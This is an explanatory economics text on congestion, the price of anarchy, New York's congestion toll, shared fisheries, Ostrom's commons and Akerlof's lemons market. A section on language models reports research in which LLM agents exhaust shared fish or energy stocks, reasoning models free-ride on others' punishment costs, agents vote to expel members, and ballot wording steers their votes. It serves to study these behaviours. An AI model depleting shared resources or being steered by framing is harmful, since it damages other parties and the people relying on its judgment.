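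### A ceiling on the loss

The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total possible. It is 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3 for Pigou's roads and 80 ÷ 64.7, or about 1.24, for Braess's network with the link. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that, if delay on each road rises linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic, the price of anarchy can't exceed 4/3 in a network of any size, so Pigou's two roads already reach the maximum.

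The proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement, road by road. Let *f* be the traffic on a road in equilibrium and *g* its traffic in the best arrangement. When *x* cars use the road, its delay is *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are nonnegative. Let *E* be the total driving time in equilibrium and *B* the total in the best arrangement.

1. Freeze every road's delay at its equilibrium level. Nobody has a quicker route at those delays, so if everyone drove the routes of the best arrangement, the total would be at least *E*.
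2. The frozen delays overstate *B* on roads that are busier in equilibrium. On such a road the overstatement is *g* cars times *a*(*f* − *g*). The product *g*(*f* − *g*) is largest when *g* is half of *f*, so the overstatement is at most *af*²/4. That is no more than a quarter of *f*(*af* + *b*), the time drivers spend on the road in equilibrium.
3. Adding up the roads, *E* is at most *B* + *E*/4. So *E* is at most 4/3 of *B*.

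The first step resembles the proof of the first welfare theorem, with delays in place of prices. In that theorem, adding up the costs completes the proof. On the roads, delays change when drivers switch routes, and the second step limits the effect of those changes.

The limit depends on how sharply delay rises with traffic. If the narrow road takes *x*ᵈ hours instead of *x*, everyone still chooses it and takes an hour, but the best arrangement becomes much faster as *d* grows.

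| Power *d* | Best average time | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| 2 | 36.9 minutes | 1.63 |
| 4 | 27.9 minutes | 2.15 |
| 10 | 17.1 minutes | 3.51 |

With the tenth power, moving 21 percent of the drivers to the wide road would cut the narrow road's time from an hour to under six minutes. Roughgarden showed that the ratio of equilibrium to best achievable travel time in this example, for each power, is also the maximum for any network whose delays are polynomials of that power or less. Engineers' standard formula for road delay uses a fourth power, so 2.15 is probably a better guide to real roads than 4/3. The ratio has no maximum if delay can follow any formula. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) explains that the best achievable average travel time in this example shrinks towards zero as the power grows, while the equilibrium average stays at one hour.

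Roughgarden and Tardos found one guarantee that holds however steeply delay rises with traffic. Drivers choosing their own routes never spend more total time than a perfect planner would need for twice as many cars. The ceilings rise when each player is large enough to affect traffic on its own. With linear delay and a finite number of players, the ceiling is 2.5, a result that *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (2012) credits to two separate groups. These are all worst cases, and a given city may lose far less.

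### Why drivers settle down

This matters mainly if drivers eventually stop switching routes. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that they do, as long as they switch one at a time and each switch makes the driver's own trip quicker.

Four drivers each choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow one takes 14 minutes times the number of cars on it. Rosenthal's potential is the sum, over all roads, of the delays with one car, with two cars, and so on up to the number of cars actually on the road.

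| Cars on the narrow road | Potential | Total driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 240 minutes |
| 1 | 194 | 194 minutes |
| 2 | 162 | 176 minutes |
| 3 | 144 | 186 minutes |
| 4 | 140 | 224 minutes |

When the third driver moves over, the wide road's part of the potential falls by 60 and the narrow road's part rises by 42. Those are the driver's old and new travel times, so the potential falls by 18, the number of minutes the driver saves. In any network, a switch changes the potential by as much as it changes the switching driver's travel time, so every switch that saves the driver time lowers the potential. There are only finitely many ways to arrange the cars, and none can recur while the potential keeps falling, so the switching has to stop. It stops where no driver can gain by changing routes alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

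The potential keeps falling after total driving time starts to rise, because it includes the delay each car would meet on arriving at a road but not the delay that car causes to those already there. The four drivers therefore move past the best arrangement, two cars on each road, and end up driving 56 minutes each.

Rosenthal's argument doesn't cover drivers who all react to yesterday's traffic at once. With two identical roads, they might all switch each morning to the one that was emptier the day before. Even if drivers switch one at a time, traffic on a large network may take an enormous number of steps to settle. In 2009 Roughgarden showed that ceilings like 4/3 often hold even if traffic never settles.

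His result uses regret, which is a driver's average delay minus the average delay on the single route that would have been best in hindsight, given what everyone else did. Simple learning rules push regret towards zero. One such rule picks routes at random, favouring those that have performed better so far. If every driver's regret is close to zero, average total driving time can exceed the same ceiling only very slightly, even if traffic never stops shifting.

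The 4/3 bound carries over because only the first step of its proof uses the equilibrium, and that step requires only that drivers couldn't have saved time by sticking to the routes of the best arrangement. Drivers without regret satisfy this on average. The second step holds for any traffic. Roughgarden found that many other bounds on the price of anarchy, including the 2.5 for large players, have proofs of the same form, so they carry over too. The agents don't need to know the network or one another's aims, but they do need some way to find out how other routes perform. Learning doesn't remove the loss, since on Pigou's roads nearly all drivers without regret still end up on the narrow one.

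### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

Pigou's remedy was to charge people for the harm they do to others. If *x* cars use a road and each takes ℓ(*x*) hours, their total travel time is *x*·ℓ(*x*). One more car raises that total by ℓ(*x*) + *x*·ℓ′(*x*). The first term is the new driver's own travel time, which the driver already considers. The second is the extra delay per car, ℓ′(*x*), times the number of cars slowed, and the toll should equal this second term.

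On the narrow road, the extra delay per unit of traffic is 1, so the toll is *x*, which is the value of half an hour when half the drivers are on it. If drivers value their time at $20 an hour, that is $10. The narrow road now takes half an hour and costs $10, which is equivalent to an hour on the wide road, so the even split becomes an equilibrium. To set the toll, the authority needs to know how traffic affects delay and what time is worth to drivers, but not where any particular person is going or why.

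But no driver is better off. Everyone used to drive for an hour. Now some still do, and the rest drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour to them. The whole gain, a quarter of an hour per driver, ends up as toll revenue. Drivers fare worse in Braess's network. The right tolls cut average driving time there from 80 minutes to 64.7, but driving time plus toll is equivalent to 90 minutes on every route. Drivers who oppose a toll may therefore understand it perfectly well. They come out ahead only if the revenue buys something they want, or if they value their time more than most people do.

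A road authority can even help by making roads slower. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that, on networks of two parallel roads with linear delay, well-chosen extra delays lower the worst-case ratio of total travel time to the optimum from 4/3 to about 1.19, even counting the added delay. A toll is usually preferable because the revenue can be spent.

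### New York's toll

On January 5, 2025, New York became the first American city to charge drivers for entering its center. Car drivers pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street during peak hours, which run from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends. Overnight, they pay a quarter of that. Truck drivers pay more. Two highways along the rivers are exempt. Passengers pay 75 cents for each taxi trip in the zone and $1.50 for each Uber or Lyft trip.

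This is a crude version of Pigou's charge, because a driver pays the same at 6 in the morning as in the evening rush, and the same whether they park right away or drive around all day.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) runs both the toll and the city's public transit. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) found that 11 percent fewer vehicles entered between January and October 2025 than would have without the toll, or about 21.6 million fewer. The cameras count entries reliably, but the MTA estimated the comparison figure from counts made on October days in 2022 and 2023, adjusted for the season. The hourly pattern is better evidence that drivers were responding to the price, because weekday entries rose only in the hour just before the peak toll begins at 5 a.m.

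Traffic has not risen again so far. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of the MTA's open records, found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 percent lower than a year earlier. If the first year's 11 percent reduction is right, traffic would be about 14 percent below the no-toll estimate. The MTA's own figure in November 2026 was 15 percent (Nessen, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, 2026).

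It is harder to say how much faster the streets became, because the measures disagree:

- The MTA reports that average speeds in the zone and on the exempt highways rose 4.6 percent from 2024 to 2025 during peak toll hours. On the bridges and tunnels leading in, morning speeds rose 23 percent, and in the Holland Tunnel they went from 10.8 to 16.2 miles an hour.
- Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted mix of other cities. They estimate that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 percent. Their first version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), covered only the first two months and put the gain at 15 percent.
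- The city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles an hour, which SparkyData notes is the lowest in the city's open records.

Comparing New York with other cities is the best guide to the toll's effect, because roadworks, deliveries and the general level of traffic also change speeds. The comparison assumes that those cities show what would have happened in New York without the toll. The MTA's year-on-year gain in weekday speeds shrank from 8.6 percent in March 2025 to 2.1 percent in October, so the early estimates may be too high for later years.

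### Who gained and who paid

Most people who pay the full toll probably lose, counting only their own travel time. In the first version of their paper, Cook and colleagues estimated that someone who drives into the zone every weekday saves 12.5 hours a year on the way in. At $9 a day, that driver pays about $2,340 a year, or $187 for each hour saved. The trip home is slightly faster too, but most would still have to value their time at well over $100 an hour for the toll to be worth it, though drivers at the worst crossings save more time.

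Cook and colleagues find that most of the total gain went to drivers who pay no toll. Many roads outside the zone carry cars on their way to it, so speeds rose there too. Trips that never enter the zone became only a little faster, but they vastly outnumber tolled ones. One version of the paper estimates that drivers as a whole gained at least $14.3 million a week, before counting anything the revenue pays for. On Pigou's two roads, drivers as a group gain nothing until somebody spends the revenue. New York did better because the toll reduced traffic on untolled roads, and because many of those roads were at the point where removing a few cars speeds up traffic a lot.

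In the first two months, average speeds on roads within the Bronx fell by 2.5 percent, although trips from the Bronx into the zone became faster. Trips into the zone sped up by 8 to 9 percent for neighborhoods at every income level, but the $9 charge is a larger burden for a poorer driver. Low-income residents who register get half off after their first ten trips in a month.

Some people stopped going to the zone, but more seem to have changed how they got there. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes*, compared actual trips with a forecast based on earlier data. Trips of all kinds in the zone were nearly 10 percent below the forecast, while citywide ridership was 6 percent above it on the subway and 6.4 percent above it on buses. The subway and buses gained about 31 million rides, while there were about 2 million fewer trips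 overall. Cook and colleagues found little effect on consumer spending, foot traffic or air quality. Ambulances also responded faster, and Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, argue that the usual cost-benefit analyses understate the toll's value by leaving this out.

After operating costs, the toll brought in over $550 million in its first year. The money goes to public transit and is supposed to support $15 billion of projects, including new subway signals and an extension of the Second Avenue line. People who switched to the subway will get some of it back through better service, but people who must drive mostly won't.

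Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the scheme charges the wrong vehicles. A taxi passenger pays 75 cents and a private driver pays $9, yet private cars are a minority of the traffic inside the zone. A car delays the traffic behind it by the same amount whoever is driving, so by Pigou's rule the charge should depend on how much a vehicle drives in the zone and when. The 2026 counts fit their criticism. Weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell 7 percent from the year before, while entries by taxis and ride-hail cars rose 2 percent and made up more than a third of the total.

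Attempts to end the toll have also failed so far. The federal government demanded in February 2025 that New York stop charging it, and a federal judge ruled against the government in March 2026. In July, an appeals court also turned down two suburban counties that wanted the toll stopped, according to *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* (Uebelacker, 2026). The federal government's appeal was still pending in November, according to *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026), an article in a publication that supports the toll. On November 18, the same federal administration offered $100 million in grants that other large cities can use for several purposes, including their own congestion tolls.

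Only 29 percent of New York residents supported the toll in December 2024, the month before it began. Support for Stockholm's toll rose from 36 percent before it started to 66 percent a year later. New York's toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

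## Fishers sharing a stock: when restraint pays only if others show it

A fisher who takes another ton from a shared stock leaves less for everyone else and, like a driver who joins a busy road, pays nothing for the harm. With enough fishers, this externality can destroy nearly all the value of a fishery. But unlike most drivers in heavy traffic, fishers often know each other and return to the same water every season, so each can hold back on condition that the others do.

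### Gordon's fishery and Hardin's pasture

People who fish rich waters often earn little. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced this to the fact that nobody owns a fish until somebody catches it. If a fishing ground brings in more than it costs to fish, more boats come, and each one reduces what the others catch. Boats keep coming until the average boat only just covers its costs, so the fishers together spend as much on boats, fuel and labour as the catch is worth. A single owner would stop adding boats much earlier, when one more would cost more than it added to the value of the total catch. Anthony Scott worked out that case in 1955, and Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that he and Gordon usually get the credit for first stating the theory.

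One fisher's restraint does little good if anybody can fish. *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’* (Karpoff, 2021) quotes two government biologists who saw this in Alaska in 1919. They wrote that a canner's competitors would "thankfully accept and place in cans" whatever fish he left to spawn.

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made the problem famous with the example of a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow gets the whole benefit but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's main subject was population growth. He thought people's freedom to have children would ruin the earth in the same way, and he wanted coercive limits on it.

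Karpoff argues that Hardin got the cause wrong. In Gordon's account, the problem arises because no one has the right to keep others out, and it can occur without a growing population or an exhausted stock. Even two boats racing to the best spot waste part of what the fish are worth. This seems right. If the cause is open access, an owner or a village that can exclude outsiders may solve the problem without limiting population. Hardin mentioned private property as a solution, but only in passing.

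### How the loss grows with the number of fishers

Suppose *n* fishers share a lake. Each chooses an effort *x* and earns *x* times (1 − total effort) after costs, where total effort is the sum of all the fishers' efforts. If total effort reaches 1, nobody earns anything.

The group earns most when total effort is ½, which brings in ½ × ½ = ¼. If two fishers, Ann and Ben, split this equally, each puts in an effort of ¼ and earns ⅛, or 0.125. But if Ben's effort is ¼ and Ann's is *x*, she earns *x*(¾ − *x*), which is largest when *x* is ⅜. Her earnings then rise to about 0.141, and Ben's fall to about 0.094.

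A little more effort earns a fisher the going return, 1 minus total effort, but it also lowers the return on the effort that fisher already makes. In equilibrium the two effects balance, so each fisher's effort *x* equals 1 minus total effort. With *n* fishers, each therefore chooses *x* = 1/(*n* + 1), and together they earn *n*/(*n* + 1)². This is a fraction 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the best possible total, ¼.

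| Fishers | Total effort | Share of the best total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4% |

A lone fisher bears all the harm of overfishing and so avoids it. One of two fishers bears half the harm, and one of a hundred bears a hundredth. As the number grows, the fishery's value shrinks towards zero, which is Gordon's result. (The same algebra describes rival sellers of a single good, except that there the sellers' loss is a gain for buyers.)

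For a large group of *n* fishers, the best possible total is roughly *n*/4 times the equilibrium total. This ratio grows without limit as the group grows, unlike the ratio for roads with linear delay, which is at most 4/3.

Much of this contrast comes from what theorists chose to measure. If a share *x* of drivers take the narrow road in Pigou's example, each of them saves 1 − *x* hours compared with taking the wide one. The average saving over all drivers is *x*(1 − *x*), the same formula as the fishers' total earnings. In equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road and saves nothing, so drivers too lose everything they could have gained from it. Total driving time is only a third above the minimum because most of that time is unavoidable. The price of anarchy can therefore be low even when people lose the whole benefit that a shared resource could bring.

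### Fishing the same lake every season

Now suppose Ann and Ben fish the same lake every season, and the stock recovers fully between seasons. They agree on an effort of ¼ each. If either breaks the agreement, both return to the equilibrium effort of ⅓ forever.

1. Keeping the agreement earns ⅛ a season.
2. Breaking it earns 9/64 in the first season, a gain of 1/64.
3. From then on, each earns only 1/9 a season, a loss of 1/72 every time.

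Suppose each fisher values next season's earnings at a fraction *δ* of this season's, those of the season after at *δ*², and so on. All later seasons together then count *δ*/(1 − *δ*) times as much as the present one. Restraint pays if *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × 1/72 is at least 1/64, so *δ* must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

The fraction *δ* reflects both impatience and the chance that the fishing ends. If Ann values future money fully but there is an even chance each year that Ben will sell his boat, *δ* is 0.5 and the agreement fails. It also fails if both know in advance which season will be the last. Neither would hold back in that season, so neither could deter overfishing the season before by threatening to stop holding back. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season, so neither would hold back in any of them.

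Larger groups need more patience. For *n* fishers, *δ* must be at least (*n* + 1)²/(*n*² + 6*n* + 1), which is about 0.75 for ten fishers and 0.96 for a hundred. In a group of ten, a fisher who cheats triples their earnings for a season.

The threat is credible, because once Ben is overfishing, Ann does best by overfishing too. But carrying it out hurts the fishers who kept their word as much as the one who cheated. The threat also works only if everyone can see what everyone else caught. If Ann mistakes a lucky catch for cheating even once, cooperation ends for good.

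### The folk theorem

This is one case of the folk theorem, a result about repeated games that got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. Suppose an outcome gives every player more than they would get in an equilibrium of the single round. If the players care enough about the future, that outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, which they sustain by threatening to go back to the single-round equilibrium.

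The theorem shows that self-interested people can cooperate with no one in charge, but it gives little reason to expect that they will. Overfishing every season remains an equilibrium however patient Ann and Ben are, since neither gains by holding back alone. They could also settle on efforts of 0.30 each, which wastes 4 percent of the best total. Or Ann could choose 0.27 and Ben 0.23, which wastes nothing but gives Ann 0.135 and Ben 0.115. Ben still does better than the 0.111 he would get if both overfished, so if *δ* is above about 0.82 he has no reason to break the agreement. With harsher punishments, even some outcomes worse than constant overfishing become equilibria.

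In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the theorem that also covers players who change partners but can see each other's records. They then tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They told each model to maximize its own points. On a scale from 0 percent (everyone defects) to 100 percent (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7 percent in games played once. When they kept the same partner and each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, they averaged 59 percent. With changing partners, they reached only 23 to 32 percent, although full cooperation was an equilibrium there too.

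Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less. Under this competition, average payoffs rose to 99 percent of the cooperative level in the repeated games with a fixed partner and fell to 2 percent in the one-off games.

### Ostrom's villages

Hardin's herders cannot change the rules they live under, unlike many of the people the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes pastures, forests, irrigation systems and fisheries whose users had managed them for generations, often under rules they had made themselves. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

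One of her cases is a pasture, like Hardin's. In the Swiss village of Törbel, families owned their own fields and shared the grazing land higher up the mountain. In 1483 the villagers signed articles setting up an association to regulate the shared land. Outsiders who bought land in Törbel could graze animals on it only if the existing members admitted them.

A rule from 1517 prohibited villagers from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed over the winter. Families grew their winter hay on their own fields, so the size of those fields limited their herds. The rule was easy to check because the cows all went up at the start of summer and someone counted them. A local official fined anyone who sent too many, keeping half the money. The villagers voted on the rules and elected the officials, and the pasture stayed productive for centuries.

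The rules in Törbel changed the herders' problem in several ways. New herders could not keep arriving until the pasture was worth nothing. Anyone who cheated paid a fine, while the others carried on as before. The official also had his own reason to enforce the rule.

Ostrom found eight conditions that most of the lasting arrangements met:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
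- The limits on use suit local conditions, and what people put in matches what they get out.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments accept the users' right to organize.
- For large resources, small local groups work within larger ones.

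When fishers punish a first violation with a small penalty instead of overfishing for ever, one mistake or one bad year does not end their cooperation.

Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that a shared resource must end in ruin. It doesn't show how often users succeed, since she looked for arrangements that had lasted. Her book also describes failures, such as the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where too many boats kept competing for the fish. Making and enforcing rules also takes money and effort. Karpoff cites the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1967 that people create exclusive rights once their losses from overuse exceed the expense of setting up and enforcing those rights. The conditions are much harder to meet for fish that cross an ocean than for cows grazing on a mountain.

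### Language models in a fishing village

A program that serves its owner faithfully may still overfish, because the owner's interests conflict with other people's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such dilemmas among the risks of letting many AI agents interact. Researchers have mostly studied these dilemmas in versions of GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built for *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether LLM agents can manage a shared resource.

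In GovSim's fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. A run succeeds if the fishery lasts 12 months.

Each agent can take 10 tons a month without shrinking the stock, or 120 tons over the year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average. Even a selfish agent has good reason to hold back while the others do. It could take the 60 tons its partners leave in the first month, but then it would catch nothing for the rest of the year.

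Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and two similar problems, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going in 53 percent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent, while most of the others never succeeded and often exhausted the resource in the first month. When the better models couldn't talk to each other, overuse rose by 22 percent. When one greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three months, the group's survival rate fell to 33 percent.

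These models seem to have failed largely because they did not foresee the result of everyone's choices. When Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink, the resource lasted four months longer on average. *Kant-Q* (2026) takes the same idea further with simple learning programs that share a copy of GovSim's fishery. The learning method finds a single rule for all the agents, and each catches the full 120 tons. This works because no agent can choose a different rule from the others, so none has to resist the temptation to cheat.

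### Newer models, with plenty of fish and with too few

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needed 7 tons a round to survive, and any agent that fell short and had no savings left dropped out permanently. The five agents in each group ran on the same model and could talk to each other.

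In half the runs, the agents could also make laws by writing short computer programs, which could cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. The software tested each proposal, the agents voted on it, and any law that won a majority applied automatically from then on. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving.

| Fish available | Without laws | With laws |
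|---|---|---|
| More than the five need | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole run | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few for all five | 0% | 2.5% |

Without laws and with ample fish, 72.5 percent of runs lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left. That is higher than GPT-4o's 53 percent in the original experiment, though the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Not every newer model improved. Five GPT-5.4 mini agents succeeded in every run, but groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and wiped out the fish after fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 groups never overfished, but in every run some agents starved while the lake still had fish.

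The laws helped Haiku most, raising its successes from none to four runs in five. Over all eight models, the improvement with ample fish could still be chance, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons.

Scarcity was much harder to handle because the agents' interests conflicted more. When the lake could not feed all five agents, someone had to leave or starve unless the group had savings. The agents often proposed laws to expel members but almost always voted them down. Across all runs with laws, they passed 1.6 percent of the proposals that named who would leave. When Rehm gave the group 100 tons in savings at the start, it succeeded in 27.5 percent of runs with too few fish, nearly always by sharing the savings and keeping all five members.

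The voting also depended heavily on how the ballot presented the law. Rehm had the models vote on two versions of a law that expelled an agent. They approved it 8 percent of the time when it took effect at once and the ballot named the agent, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would come only in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Most of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had generally understood it. Whoever designs the ballot may therefore find it easy to steer agents that make their own rules.

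Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found a similar divide between plenty and scarcity among agents that could not talk. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled fastest at intermediate levels. Each copy had instructions to keep its own power supply going. All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet their needs. When their needs exceeded the maximum refill rate by 10 or 20 percent, all three ran the reserve down, though they could have used less.

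Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would have kept the reserve going if each round counted 95 percent as much as the one before, so selfishness did not make this outcome unavoidable. The language models behaved as if they cared much less about the future, which undermined their own aim.

People may be better than LLM agents at preserving a shared stock. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) reports that groups of LLM agents playing an apple-gathering game used up all the apples within 250 steps. Human groups made their apples last for 1,000 steps with slower regrowth, whether or not they could talk.

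### Leaders and punishment

Giving the agents a leader can help the stock last, even if the leader has no power over anyone's catch. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents, four candidates proposed policies each round, and the other four voted. The winner opened the discussion and reported on the catch. The stock lasted all six rounds in 63 percent of runs with elections and in none of the runs without a leader.

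Some of this gain probably came from the candidates' characters, since Faulkner and colleagues had told some candidates to be altruistic, and those candidates caught very little. But even groups whose candidates leaned towards selfishness succeeded half the time. Having a good leader mattered more than holding elections. Groups with a permanent leader who cared about the others succeeded in 90 percent of runs, while groups with a permanent competitive leader never succeeded. Voters usually chose candidates who cared about the group, so elections mainly protected groups from being stuck with a bad leader.

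Punishing cheats creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits from it but only the punisher gives something up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested this in a game where agents could put tokens into a common pool that benefited everyone. In each round, they chose between a group without punishment and a group whose members could spend a token to punish one another. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), models built for step-by-step reasoning more often avoided spending tokens on punishment and lived off what others put in, which left everyone worse off. Törbel avoided this problem by letting its official keep half of each fine.

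More reasoning doesn't always make agents less cooperative, though. In Rehm's fishery with too few fish, letting the agents reason at length before proposing laws and voting raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. The agents proposed and passed more laws to expel members, and every successful group had shrunk.

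## Used cars, expert advice and persuasion: markets where buyers cannot judge quality

Törbel's grazing rule was easy to enforce because anyone could count cows. But buyers often can't check a product's quality, which only the seller knows. The first welfare theorem assumes that buyers can judge what they buy. When they can't, a market can fail even if everyone takes prices as given and no trade harms an outsider.

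### How bad cars drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970) explained the problem with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field when Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in economics.

Suppose 1,000 people own used cars. Each owner knows what his car is worth to him, and these values are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so if every car were sold, buyers and sellers would share an average gain of $500 per car. Buyers know all this, but they can't tell one car from another, so every car has to sell at the same price.

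If all the cars were for sale, the average one would be worth $1,500 to a buyer. But that price doesn't last:

1. At $1,500, owners who value their cars at more than $1,500 keep them. The remaining cars are worth $750 to their owners on average, and $1,125 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,500.
2. At $1,125, more owners withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth about $844 to buyers.
3. At $844, it is worth about $633, and so on.

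At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and ¾*p* to a buyer. Buyers would lose at every price above zero, so nobody sells a car, and buyers and sellers miss out on $500,000 of possible gains.

The market collapses because owners know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so when the price falls, the owners of the best cars withdraw first. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would all sell for anything over $1,000 and buyers would pay up to $1,500, so all the cars would sell. An owner who offers a bad car also lowers what buyers will pay for everyone else's, which is an externality. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money cheated buyers lose.

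The market collapses completely only because some of the cars are worth nothing. Suppose inspectors kept every car below a certain value off the market, and enough buyers competed to bid the price up to what the average remaining car is worth to them.

| Lowest value allowed (to the owner) | Cars sold | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0 | 0% |
| $500 | 500 | 50% |
| $667 | 667 | 89% |
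| $1,000 | 500 | 75% |

Ignoring the cost of inspections, a moderate standard saves most of the market, but a stricter one keeps out cars that would have sold anyway.

Akerlof thought the same process explained why Americans over 65 had trouble buying health insurance. When premiums rise, the healthiest people drop out first, which raises the insurer's cost per customer and pushes premiums up again. In a 1956 survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Akerlof noted that most medical insurance was group insurance for people in work, so many people may have lost their cover by retiring.

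### Warranties, certificates and reputations

People do buy used cars, partly because sellers have found ways to prove quality or vouch for it, such as offering a warranty. Suppose a new engine costs $1,000, and the current one has a 5 percent chance of failing in a good car and a 60 percent chance in a bad one. A promise to replace it costs the owner of the good car $50 on average and the owner of the bad car $600. If buyers will pay $300 more for a car with a warranty, only the owner of the good car gains by offering one, so buyers can trust the warranty as a sign of quality. But the warranty is useful only if the seller is solvent and easy to find when the engine fails, and a buyer with a warranty may drive less carefully.

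A certificate from an honest inspector can also reverse the collapse. If inspection is free, the owner of the best car gets a certificate. The owner of the best remaining car then does the same so that buyers don't lump it in with worse ones, and so on down to the worst car. Lecture notes from MIT call this the full disclosure principle and describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle.

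Inspection is rarely free. If it costs $200 per car and buyers pay as much as a certified car is worth to them, owners gain from certification only if they value their cars at more than $400, so 800 of the 1,000 cars sell. After $160,000 in inspection fees, the total gain from trade is $320,000, out of a possible $500,000.

Reputation works by turning single purchases into repeated ones. Akerlof pointed out that American chain restaurants were mostly on highways between cities, where few customers were local. A traveller may never return to the same restaurant but will pass others in the chain, and can avoid them all after one bad meal. The chain therefore risks losing future business if it serves bad food, and the same kind of threat kept Ann and Ben from overfishing their lake.

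Trusted sellers may be scarce, however, and can then charge more. In Indian villages, moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 percent interest while the big city banks' best rates were 6 to 10 percent. Akerlof argued that the moneylender knew who would repay, whereas an outsider who offered cheaper loans would attract the worst borrowers and lose money. Local knowledge made lending possible but also protected the lender from competition, so solving the problem of hidden quality can undermine price-taking.

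### Whether a government could do better

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) proved in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that markets with imperfect information are generally inefficient. The remedy they studied, a small tax or subsidy, doesn't require the government to observe the quality of each car or how much care each person takes.

Fire insurance illustrates the argument. Insured people take less care, because the insurer pays for the damage. Insurers can't watch their customers, so each person's carelessness raises everyone's premium slightly. Suppose a subsidy cuts the price of a fire extinguisher from $30 to $28. The extra buyers are people who thought one was worth between $28 and $30, so each extra sale wastes about $1. If each extinguisher prevents $10 of insured damage, the net gain is $9 per extra sale. (The subsidy also goes to people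 who would have bought one anyway, but that only moves money from taxpayers to them.)

A small enough subsidy of this kind always produces a gain, because it changes only purchases that people were nearly indifferent about. As the subsidy grows, so does the waste per extra sale, and the best subsidy is reached when the last extra sale wastes as much as it saves. By the same reasoning, when quality is hidden, any small tax or subsidy that raises the average quality on offer helps.

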